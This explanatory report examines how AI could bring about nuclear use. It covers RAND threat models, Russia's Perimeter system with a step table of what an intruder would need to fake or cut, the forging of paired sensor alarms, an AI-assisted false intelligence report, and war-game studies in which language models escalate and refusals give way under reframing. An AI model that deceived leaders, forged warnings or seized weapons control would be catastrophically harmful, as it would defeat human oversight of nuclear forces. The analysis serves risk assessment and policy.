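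The report describes three ways that AI might bring about nuclear use. A government could deliberately put AI into its decision chain. An AI could deceive leaders, either with "soft" disinformation about an enemy's intentions or with "hard" disinformation such as manipulated sensor data. Or an AI could gain unauthorised control, probably through computer networks, in a future when safeguards were weak. RAND also listed four things that an AI would need to cause extinction: the aim of causing it, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running without people. An AI that wanted only to frighten governments into surrendering would not need the first of these and might not need the last.

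The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns on AI risk, makes a similar objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It says that RAND's full report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks and excludes them only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. It also argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone, and gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Germany also had an army in the country to enforce the surrender, which weakens the example. An AI with a few captured missiles could make the same threat, but it would have to rely on frightened people to carry out its orders. It would also have to keep control of the missiles while their owners tried to disable them.

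Other critics doubt that human gatekeepers would hold out against a very persuasive AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, a commentary on a different RAND paper, recalls the "AI box" experiments, in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a volunteer into releasing it, and often won. The experiments were few, the participants kept the conversations secret, and the volunteers knew that nothing terrible would happen if they gave in. The volunteers also had to listen, whereas launch officers check whether a message matches the card and don't hold long conversations with whoever sent it. Persuasion is a greater danger with a president and his advisers, who discuss what is happening and may take weeks to form an opinion of an enemy.

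RAND's conclusion also assumes that the constraints stay in place. American law partly supports this assumption. According to the online encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*, section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 calls for AI not to compromise nuclear safeguards or the authentication of commands, and for "positive human action" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders wouldn't want to hand AI the most important decision of their lives anyway. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

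But the law would allow AI to enter the work around a decision. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, says that AI is already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise. It warns that safety reviewers may no longer be able to assume, as they once could, that systems mostly behave as designed or that testers can check them properly. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) reports that experts at a 2025 meeting knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to NC3.

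## Could Russia's Perimeter system be made to launch?

In the 1970s Soviet planners feared that a surprise attack would kill everyone who could order a nuclear launch, or cut the links that carried the order. They built Perimeter, which Western writers usually call the Dead Hand, so that the surviving missiles could still be launched in retaliation. It entered service in January 1985, and Russia still has it.

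Perimeter might give an intruder a way around the president's codes. The intruder would have to mislead Perimeter's crew or equipment with false evidence that a nuclear attack had killed Russia's leaders, rather than imitate one of them.

### Why the Soviet Union built it

Blair (2014) writes that Soviet leaders, unlike the Americans, refused to let commanders order retaliation themselves because they wanted to keep all authority at the top. Instead, they dug deep command bunkers and automated much of the retaliation.

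Perimeter also gave a leader a reason to wait. According to an account quoted in Daily Kos (2009), a Soviet leader warned of incoming missiles might have had only six to ten minutes to respond. If he switched Perimeter on, he could leave the decision to officers in a bunker. Retaliation would still follow if the warning was true, but if it was false, no bombs would go off and the officers would have no grounds to launch.

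It is less clear how much more willing Perimeter made Soviet leaders to wait before launching. Pavel Podvig writes in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) that from the early 1970s Soviet forces planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Blair says they also adopted launch on warning, firing before the enemy's warheads land. If Blair is right, Perimeter reduced the pressure to fire early but did not remove it.

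### From activation to launch

When early-warning systems detect an attack, the leadership can issue a "preliminary command", which enables command posts to send a launch order later. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) wrote that this command came from the General Staff, the top military headquarters, and contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles.

The command posts then wait for a launch order from the centre. If they lose contact with the leadership and have evidence of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on their territory, they can issue the order themselves. According to an account on Daily Kos, three or four duty officers sat in a concrete globe deep underground near Moscow. Their checklist required them to confirm that the leadership had switched Perimeter on, that the lines to the Kremlin and the commanders were dead, and that seismic and other evidence showed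 nuclear strikes.

Their order would go to command rockets, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. During a flight of about 30 minutes, a rocket broadcasts the launch order to the missile fields below. Surviving missiles in silos then fire automatically, bypassing their local crews and any two-person rule those crews follow. Later versions can also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

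The Soviet Union rehearsed this on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, a command rocket took off from the Kapustin Yar test site and relayed the launch order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and at first looked like an ordinary test.

Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only the rockets and their communications, one of several ways to deliver a launch order. Podvig uses "Dead Hand" for the wider arrangement that lets command posts act alone. Other writers use the two names for the same thing, which has confused the debate about automation.

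### Does a person decide?

Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, said that people in a protected command post made the final decision. He was also the source for Blair's earlier account (1993), which said that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Blair's wording suggests that the machine made the decision and people only operated some of the equipment. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) describes Yarynich's later correction. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2009) also has duty officers making the last decision, but Yarynich was an important source for that book too, so these accounts are not independent.

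The best evidence is a Soviet document from 1985. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party department for military industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". Leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and told the enemy it was on. Belyakov had no reason to mislead the colleagues he was writing for, and he would hardly have complained if such a system were already running. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on Podvig's website, concludes that the Soviet Union never built it.

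Designers had also considered command rockets that would launch automatically unless someone sent a stop order within a set time. They dropped the idea because they might not have been able to stop the process, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026).

### Recent Russian statements

Russian officers now say Perimeter has an automatic mode. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped develop the system, wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put its new automation equipment on experimental combat duty. A colonel named Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on full combat duty in 2023, after years of trials. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

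Khalin distinguishes an "automated" mode, in which a person still makes the final decision, from an "automatic" one. In the automatic mode, leaders would first have to switch the system on, but it could then launch without another human decision once its conditions were met.

In July 2025, during an online quarrel with Trump, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the dangers of the "Dead Hand", another name for Perimeter. His remark was a threat and gave no information about how the system works.

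The site is Object 1335, a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), part of a joint investigation with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, used procurement records to show that Russia greatly expanded the bunker between 2018 and 2024. The military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. Podvig accepts that Russia carried out a major upgrade but says it could not have reactivated a system it had never switched off.

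Media close to the Russian government have given different accounts of Perimeter. *Russia has modernised its "Perimeter" retaliatory nuclear strike system* (Marina Yesina, 2026), published in the government's own newspaper, relays the journalists' finding that the army had modernised the system. *A secret bunker, the "dead hand" and a new Russian nuclear weapon* (Olivera Ikodinović, 2026), published by Sputnik's Serbian edition, says reports of its reactivation are untrue.

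The procurement records are strong evidence about the bunker but reveal little about the software inside it. Khalin is well placed to know what the system can do, but Russia benefits if its enemies believe retaliation is certain. Podvig thinks the automatic capability already existed in the 1980s, although no document shows that the Soviet Union ever used it. An automatic mode therefore probably exists today, but there is no public evidence that anyone has turned it on.

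### What an intruder would have to fake or control

The table lists what an intruder would need at each step, assuming the published accounts are roughly right and a crew is on duty.

| Step | What the intruder would need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | A real preliminary command, or a forgery with the right codes | Leaders normally issue it only after a warning of attack |
| Evidence of explosions | False signals from several sensors, or a real nuclear explosion | The signals have to agree with one another |
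| Loss of contact | Every link from the bunker to the leaders and the General Staff cut | There are many links, and living leaders would try to restore them |
| Decision | Officers who believe the country is under nuclear attack | The officers can wait and look for other evidence |
| Command rockets | Working rockets and valid launch codes | Few, if the crew has already decided to launch |

Cutting the links is probably easier than the other steps because it only requires disabling equipment, although an intruder would have to cut every link at about the same time. Faking the explosions would be harder. Stuxnet did something similar, but only inside one plant that its makers had studied in detail. A real explosion might satisfy two conditions at once by setting off the sensors and destroying communications, but an intruder who could arrange one would already have captured a nuclear weapon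 by other means.

None of this would achieve anything in peacetime unless Perimeter had been activated. The intruder would have to forge the preliminary command, trick the leadership into issuing it, or wait for a crisis in which the leaders issued it themselves. An intruder who forged the command would also have to cut the leaders off from the bunker before they could say they hadn't sent it.

In the 1970s, the central command post of the Soviet rocket forces sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Podvig, citing a book by Yarynich, reports that only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognised the message as an error. It is reassuring that people may question a false activation, but the accident also shows that activation can happen when no leader intended it.

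The crew matters mainly because it can wait before launching. The officers sit in a bunker built to survive a nuclear strike, and their job is to retaliate after an attack, so they probably don't have to act within minutes. An intruder would have to keep every sensor and communication link consistent with a destroyed country for as long as the officers waited. A telephone call from Moscow or an ordinary radio station still on the air could expose the deception.

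Podvig is less confident in the crew. He asks whether it matters if an officer turns a key on seeing a red light or the signal for the light turns the key directly. If the officers had trained to obey the light without thinking, it would make little difference. The commanders who received the mistaken message did think, but they knew of no explosions and had working telephones.

Even a successful intruder could only start an attack, presumably on targets that Russian planners had already chosen. It could not redirect the missiles or call them back. This might suit an AI that wanted a nuclear war, but an AI could not use Perimeter to rule a country or bargain with one.

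### If Russia removed the crew

Removing the crew would help an intruder a great deal once leaders had activated the system in a crisis, but little in peacetime, when it would still be off. The intruder would then have to deceive only equipment, perhaps for only the few seconds a program needs to check its inputs. An intruder inside that program could change the result of the check without faking any explosions. The recent upgrade brought new equipment into the bunker, and attackers may have had a chance to tamper with some of it before delivery.

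Podvig thinks the automation to worry about comes earlier, when computers assess the warning data and someone decides whether to issue the preliminary command. If Russia automated both that decision and the one in the bunker, no person would remain in the sequence, and an intruder who could create a convincing false warning would no longer need to wait for a real crisis.

### An American Dead Hand

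The United States had command rockets too. From 1967 to 1991 its Emergency Rocket Communications System kept radio transmitters on Minuteman missiles in Missouri. In a war, a crew would have loaded an order into the transmitter and launched the missile, which would have broadcast the order to bombers, submarines and missile crews. The system had no sensors and automated no decisions, and the crews who received its message would still have had to make their usual checks. Capturing one of these rockets would not have given an intruder a valid order to send.

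In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed going much further. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), they argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond. In the version hosted by Air University, they say that a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but that a hypersonic cruise missile might take only six. They proposed that the president approve responses in advance. An AI would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it, and direct the forces.

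They considered three other options: building forces better able to survive a first strike, adopting a policy of striking first on strong warning of an attack, and placing American weapons close enough to rivals that the rivals would have equally little time to decide. They admitted that AI's failures were "numerous", and said they were more concerned about shrinking decision time than about which solution the country chose.

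The proposed American system would be easier to capture than Perimeter in one respect. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions and for silence from the leadership, whereas the American AI would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. An intruder might therefore need only to feed it false warning data, without faking an explosion or cutting off the president.

In *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) summed up the proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button". In autumn 2019 Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said nuclear command and control was the one area where the Pentagon should hesitate to use AI.

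In the most detailed reply, *Whither Skynet?* (2019), Luke O'Brien argued that the new weapons had not changed the balance much. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle gives more warning than an ordinary missile because it is slower over a long distance, and Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can't reach a headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles from submarines could hit Washington with little notice, but they could also do so in the Cold War.

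O'Brien's argument about data is stronger, because it would hold even if the threat had grown. The AI that Lowther and McGiffin cited, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, had complete information about the board. An AI relying on American sensors might not, because a rival has good reason to flood them with misleading signals before a war and to destroy them once it begins. An AI designed to ignore doubtful data might be no faster than the people it replaced.

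O'Brien also suggested cheaper ways to keep someone able to give an order, such as more mobile command posts and in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft. Another was to send submarines to sea with a letter of last resort, as Britain does. The prime minister writes instructions by hand, and the captain opens them only after concluding that the government is gone. An intruder would have to convince a submarine's officers of this to exploit such a letter.

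## Could false warnings or invented intelligence provoke a nuclear strike?

An intruder who can't forge a launch order might still deceive a president into issuing a real one. Perimeter waits for evidence of a nuclear attack, and a human leader might act on the same kind of evidence, even if it were false. The launch safeguards would not stop the order, because it would be genuine. Warning officers, intelligence analysts and the president's advisers would have to spot the deception before the president gave the order.

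An AI that tricked a president into launching missiles would have less control than one that captured them, because the president would still choose the targets. But deception might be enough for an AI that wanted two governments to destroy each other's forces.

### How a warning reaches the president

American early-warning satellites usually detect a missile launch within a minute or so, but lose the missile when its engines burn out a few minutes later. American early-warning radars can't detect the missile or its warheads until they rise above the horizon, which can take ten minutes or more for a missile fired from deep inside Russia.

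Officers look for agreement between satellites and radars before they treat an attack as confirmed, a practice called dual phenomenology. It works because the two tend to make different mistakes. In 1960 a new American radar in Greenland reported a missile attack when the moon rose over Norway. A satellite looking for rocket exhaust would not have mistaken the moon for missiles.

Waiting for radars to confirm a warning uses up time. A land-based missile takes half an hour to arrive. In that time, officers have to assess the warning, someone has to reach the president and explain the options, and the order has to get to the silos before the warheads do, so the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine might arrive in 15 minutes or less, so the radars might confirm it when there was hardly any time left.

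### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the headquarters in Colorado that warns of attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. The alarm lasted about six minutes, until officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly and learned that none had detected a missile.

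On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip failed in a NORAD communications computer. The computer constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty chip replaced some zeros with twos. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, then more than 200, and bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, officers realised that the numbers made no sense and that NORAD's own screens showed no attack. The chip caused another false alarm three days later.

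Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that a false warning nearly reached the president, probably during one of these two alarms. A military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that the Soviet Union had launched 220 missiles. Brzezinski waited for confirmation, and the aide called back to say the number was 2,200. About a minute before Brzezinski was going to phone President Carter, the aide called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

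On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched five missiles. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) explains that the system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. He told his superiors that it was malfunctioning. Petrov later told the BBC that he became sure the alarm was false only after 23 minutes, when nothing had landed.

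Messmer credits Petrov with saving the world. That may be too strong, because Petrov couldn't launch anything and his superiors might also have waited for radar confirmation. But US-Soviet relations were very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and a report of a confirmed attack would have left the leadership only minutes to decide.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. They thought the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The alarm ended within about ten minutes, when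 officers saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists still disagree about how seriously Yeltsin's staff took the alarm.

The two American alarms are the most relevant to an intruder, because both arose in computers between the sensors and the screens while the satellites and radars were working properly. The place where the sensor data came together would be a single point of failure, because an intruder that got into it would not have to deceive the satellites and radars separately.

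The accidental false alarms were also rather poor imitations of an attack. Five missiles were too few for a plausible first strike, and the numbers on the screens in 1980 kept changing for no apparent reason. An AI trying to deceive warning officers would know what they expect a real attack to look like, and could wait for a crisis before faking one. But officers in 1979 phoned the sensor sites to ask what they could see, so the AI would also have to corrupt the data at each site or imitate the people who answered.

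### What a second alarm is worth

Arithmetic shows why officers want two sensors to agree, and how an intruder could exploit this. The real figures are secret, so these are illustrative. Suppose that at a given moment in peacetime, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a sensor detects 99 percent of real attacks and, when there is no attack, gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000.

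In 10 million such moments, there would be 100 real attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms in the other 9,999,900 moments. When an officer sees an alarm, the chance that it signals a real attack is therefore 99 in 10,099, or about 1 percent.

Now suppose a second sensor, just as accurate and fully independent, also gives an alarm. It would confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only about 10 of the 10,000 false alarms, so the chance of an attack rises to 98 in 108, or about 91 percent.

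An intruder in control of both feeds can produce the second alarm whether or not there is an attack. The second alarm then doesn't rule out any of the false alarms, so the chance of a real attack stays at about 1 percent. But an officer who doesn't know about the intruder will do the same calculation as before and conclude that the chance is 91 percent.

Even a slight suspicion of forgery should greatly reduce the officer's confidence that an attack is real. If the officer thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is forging both alarms, 1,000 more of the 10 million moments would produce two false alarms. The chance of a real attack would then be 98 in about 1,108, or 9 percent.

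In a crisis, the officer would think an attack more likely even before any alarm. The second row of the table assumes a chance of 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of attack before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms | After two alarms, allowing a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone forged both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 91% |

In a crisis, one alarm leads the officer to put the chance of a real attack at 50%. Two alarms are convincing even to an officer who allows for forgery, although the officer should suspect forgery more in a crisis than in peacetime, because an intruder would probably choose a crisis to act. An intruder can therefore make an attack seem likely either by forging alarms or by feeding leaders false intelligence about an enemy's plans, which raises the estimated chance of an attack before any alarm sounds.

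### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN revealed in September that the report was false and that a chatbot had helped produce it (Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

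Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like any other report.

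The military prepared to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board it and aircraft already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation, when they discovered that AI had helped to write it and found the mistake, according to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

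The account comes from four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but China and the United States would both have had to make several more decisions before anyone considered nuclear weapons.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately comment (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate and to look for other undisclosed failures (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). In late October, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a closed-door briefing by 11 November (Wilkinson, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations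 questioned by House duo*, 2026). There seems to be no public sign that the briefing took place, or of any investigation's findings.

Nobody has suggested that the chatbot meant to deceive anyone, but a hostile AI could have written the same report, and investigators might have blamed an ordinary mistake. A hostile AI could also make a false story more convincing. If it worked for several intelligence offices, it could give each a slightly different version, and their reports would then seem to confirm one another, as two forged alarms would.

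Officials caught the error in time because they went back to the evidence. Nobody did so in another case that the senators want investigated. On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. It killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). The senators cite public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data.

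Having plenty of time doesn't guarantee that officials will check intelligence properly. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials relied heavily on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who said Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He later admitted he had made it up. The American officials had years to question him, but German intelligence controlled access to him, and many of the Americans wanted to believe his story.

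### AI advisers in simulated crises

A leader who doubts a warning might ask an AI what to do. Raskin and Garcia cite reports that in December 2025 Trump spent hours talking to Grok in the Oval Office and asked how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes workshops in which experts discussed an AI adviser with no connection to the launchers. If it worked well, it might reduce human error. But many experts worried that an enemy could subvert even a very capable adviser by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs.

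Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises. In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models play the leaders of eight fictional countries over two simulated weeks. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to a summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

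Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three newer models lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and were free to lie. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and notified only the side whose choice it had replaced.

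The table shows how often each model reached a given level, as a share of the 14 times it played a side.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's 14 percent in the last column represents two games, and in both an accident turned a less severe choice by the model into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. But no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only 25 percent of nuclear moves.

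GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. If the deadlines did have this effect, an intruder might be able to make an AI adviser's recommendations more aggressive without subverting the adviser, by forging a missile warning that leaves only a few minutes to respond.

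Simulations like this may be poor predictors of the advice a model would give real leaders. Payne's models played leaders rather than advisers, in a contest that one side would win, and some were told to play a leader who tolerated risk. A model may treat such a game as fiction, where launching a missile has no real consequences. All three models are also old now.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Each model received a fixed history of nine rounds of escalation and chose only the final move, and only the language of the prompt varied. If changing the language can change the recommendation, as the subtitle *Try Asking It in Japanese*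 implies, a leader's AI adviser might give different advice for reasons unrelated to the crisis.

The refusals are only partly reassuring, because the Pentagon has asked for models that rarely refuse, and officers who run war games with a model will already have found wording that avoids refusals. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about how often an AI would recommend a nuclear strike, but fairly good evidence that its advice can change with details its users might not notice.

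### Would leaders wait?

The best reason to think a false warning would fail is that leaders can usually wait before responding. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all have missiles on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find. A president who ignored a real warning would lose silos and cities but could still retaliate, while acting on a false one would start a nuclear war. A surprise attack is also very unlikely in peacetime, and people have doubted warnings of one before. Brzezinski waited for confirmation, and Petrov trusted his own judgement over the satellites.

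The record is less reassuring than it looks. If one of these alarms had led to a nuclear war, few people would have survived to study it. All four were accidents, so nobody was supplying more false evidence while the officers checked. Some leaders also have stronger reasons to hurry. A leader who shared the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter might not want to wait for the first explosion.

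A fake warning of a surprise attack would therefore probably fail to provoke a nuclear strike. The danger is much greater during a war between nuclear powers, when leaders already expect an attack, real missiles are in the air and some sensors may not be working. An intruder might then need to add only one false detail to mostly accurate information.

### Could AI make warnings more reliable?

AI could prevent some false alarms. Agahi describes software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The defence company Northrop Grumman was developing it for the US Space Force in 2024. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or notice that a sensor is behaving oddly. Such a check might have caught the nonsensical numbers of 1980 within seconds. Messmer adds that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide.

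But there is very little data from real nuclear crises to train such a system on, as Messmer points out, so it might misread a real crisis. The AI could also overwhelm the people it is supposed to help. Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, notes that Petrov had a single alarm and time to doubt it, and imagines an officer facing dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

Fewer accidental alarms would also make a forged one more convincing. In the peacetime example, suppose AI cut each sensor's false alarms from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. After two alarms, an officer who trusted the system would put the chance of an attack at 99.9 percent instead of 91 percent. An officer who allowed for a 1 in 10,000 chance of forgery should still put it at only about 9 percent, because better sensors would not prevent forgery.

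Forging a warning would be even easier if one AI interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, because an intruder would have to subvert only that AI. Officers could still phone the sensor sites to check, as they did in 1979, but only if the sites still had people who could read the raw data.

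## Who controls nuclear weapons when governments break down?

Officers still know whose orders to expect when their leader has been deceived, but they may not during a coup or the collapse of a state. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects histories of several such crises, which give some idea of how the custodians of nuclear weapons behave when they can't be sure who is in charge.

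Control of a nuclear weapon has three parts: physical possession, the technical ability to make it explode where intended, and recognised authority to order its use. Governments normally divide these parts among different people on purpose. A guard at a storage site has possession but no codes, while a president has authority but does not physically hold the weapons. Authority would probably be the most useful part for an AI, because people who accepted its orders would supply the weapons and codes.

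### Algiers, 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals who opposed independence for Algeria, then French territory, began a coup in Algiers. France was preparing to test a plutonium device at Reggan, about 1,000 miles to the south in the Sahara. Maurice Challe, one of the four, telephoned General Jean Thiry, who commanded the tests, and said, "Refrain from detonating your little bomb, keep it for us."

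The technicians had postponed the test to 1 May, but President de Gaulle wanted it sooner, and Paris ordered it for 24 April or soon after. Thiry hesitated for about a day. The base took its orders about tests from Paris, but for its defence it answered to a regional command, which told its units to obey Challe. An engineer eventually drove the core to the test tower in a small Citroën, while a heavily guarded convoy travelled empty. Thiry set off the device at dawn on 25 April, despite a sandstorm. Nobody at Reggan knew that the putsch had collapsed four hours earlier. The device yielded roughly one kiloton instead of the expected 6 to 18.

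The rebels might have seized the device, but they could hardly have used it as a weapon, because the equipment for assembling and detonating it was in the tower. In his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais, Tertrais doubts that they came close to seizing it and thinks de Gaulle mainly wanted to show that he was still in charge. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, in the same book, are more worried, because the outcome depended on one general, who seriously considered the rebels' request. Brian Jenkins, an expert on terrorism, dismissed the story in 2008 but later wrote a book about it. According to RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013), the generals "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device".

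### China's Cultural Revolution

In China, Mao himself encouraged the upheaval, so rival factions could all claim to be acting for him. Mark Stokes's chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais describes how engineers at the main nuclear weapons factory split into two camps in September 1966. The next month, the missile force launched a live 12-kiloton warhead over populated parts of the country, and some people believed the test was unauthorised. In January 1967 a group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities. A regional commander then threatened to seize the test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, the movement's young radicals. Radicals from the weapons factory also helped occupy a newspaper building, and soldiers killed 169 civilians when they took it back. In March the army took over the factory.

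It was unclear who held the warheads and who had authority over them, though there is too little public evidence to show how close any faction came to taking one. Chinese leaders seem to have learned from the experience. They moved the warheads to a complex under a mountain and gave them to a unit separate from the missile brigades, so a faction that captured a missile base would find few warheads there.

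### Gorbachev's command case

On 18 August 1991 a group that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, isolated President Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. At 4:32 pm the KGB cut his communications, which disconnected the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. In *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, Tsypkin (2004) translates testimony from the officers who looked after it. They were supposed to obey only the president, but KGB guards decided who could reach him. One of the plotters, General Varennikov, told the senior officer on duty that the lines would be down for 24 hours and that Gorbachev knew about it. The next day the officers flew to Moscow with the case, after someone had erased its memory. The Moscow Times reported that Gorbachev's connection came back only after he returned to Moscow early on 22 August.

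Gorbachev could no longer use his authority, but it is less clear who gained that ability. Vice-President Yanaev claimed the presidency, but Tsypkin found no evidence that anyone gave him a nuclear briefcase. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff already had their own briefcases. Tsypkin's sources say that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to block the plotters' orders, and that operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining briefcases.

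Nikolai Sokov, a contributor to Sokolski and Tertrais, gives a more alarming account, in which the plotters put the nuclear forces on higher alert. An airman told him that crews at a base near Khabarovsk, in the far east, loaded nuclear weapons onto aircraft for the first time he could remember and received envelopes containing targets and arming codes. The base relaxed its alert after an hour. Both accounts could be true, because an order to load aircraft does not have to go through the system that authorises a launch. Sokov's story comes from a single unnamed witness, but if it is right, the crews obeyed the plotters without knowing whether the plotters had any right to give orders.

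Officials said at the time that there had been nothing to fear. The Soviet foreign minister said the command structure "was not changed or modified in any way", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Soviet Official Offer Reassurances on A-Arms* (1991). But several American experts and a leading Soviet scientist told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the system had been at risk. The US senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about it two weeks later and was not reassured by the answer, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

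### Ukraine's inherited warheads

The Soviet Union broke up four months after the coup, leaving about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine. Russian President Boris Yeltsin took over Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase. He was supposed to consult the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over a special telephone line before using the weapons, but they had no way to stop him. Ukraine discussed installing equipment that would let it block a launch from its territory.

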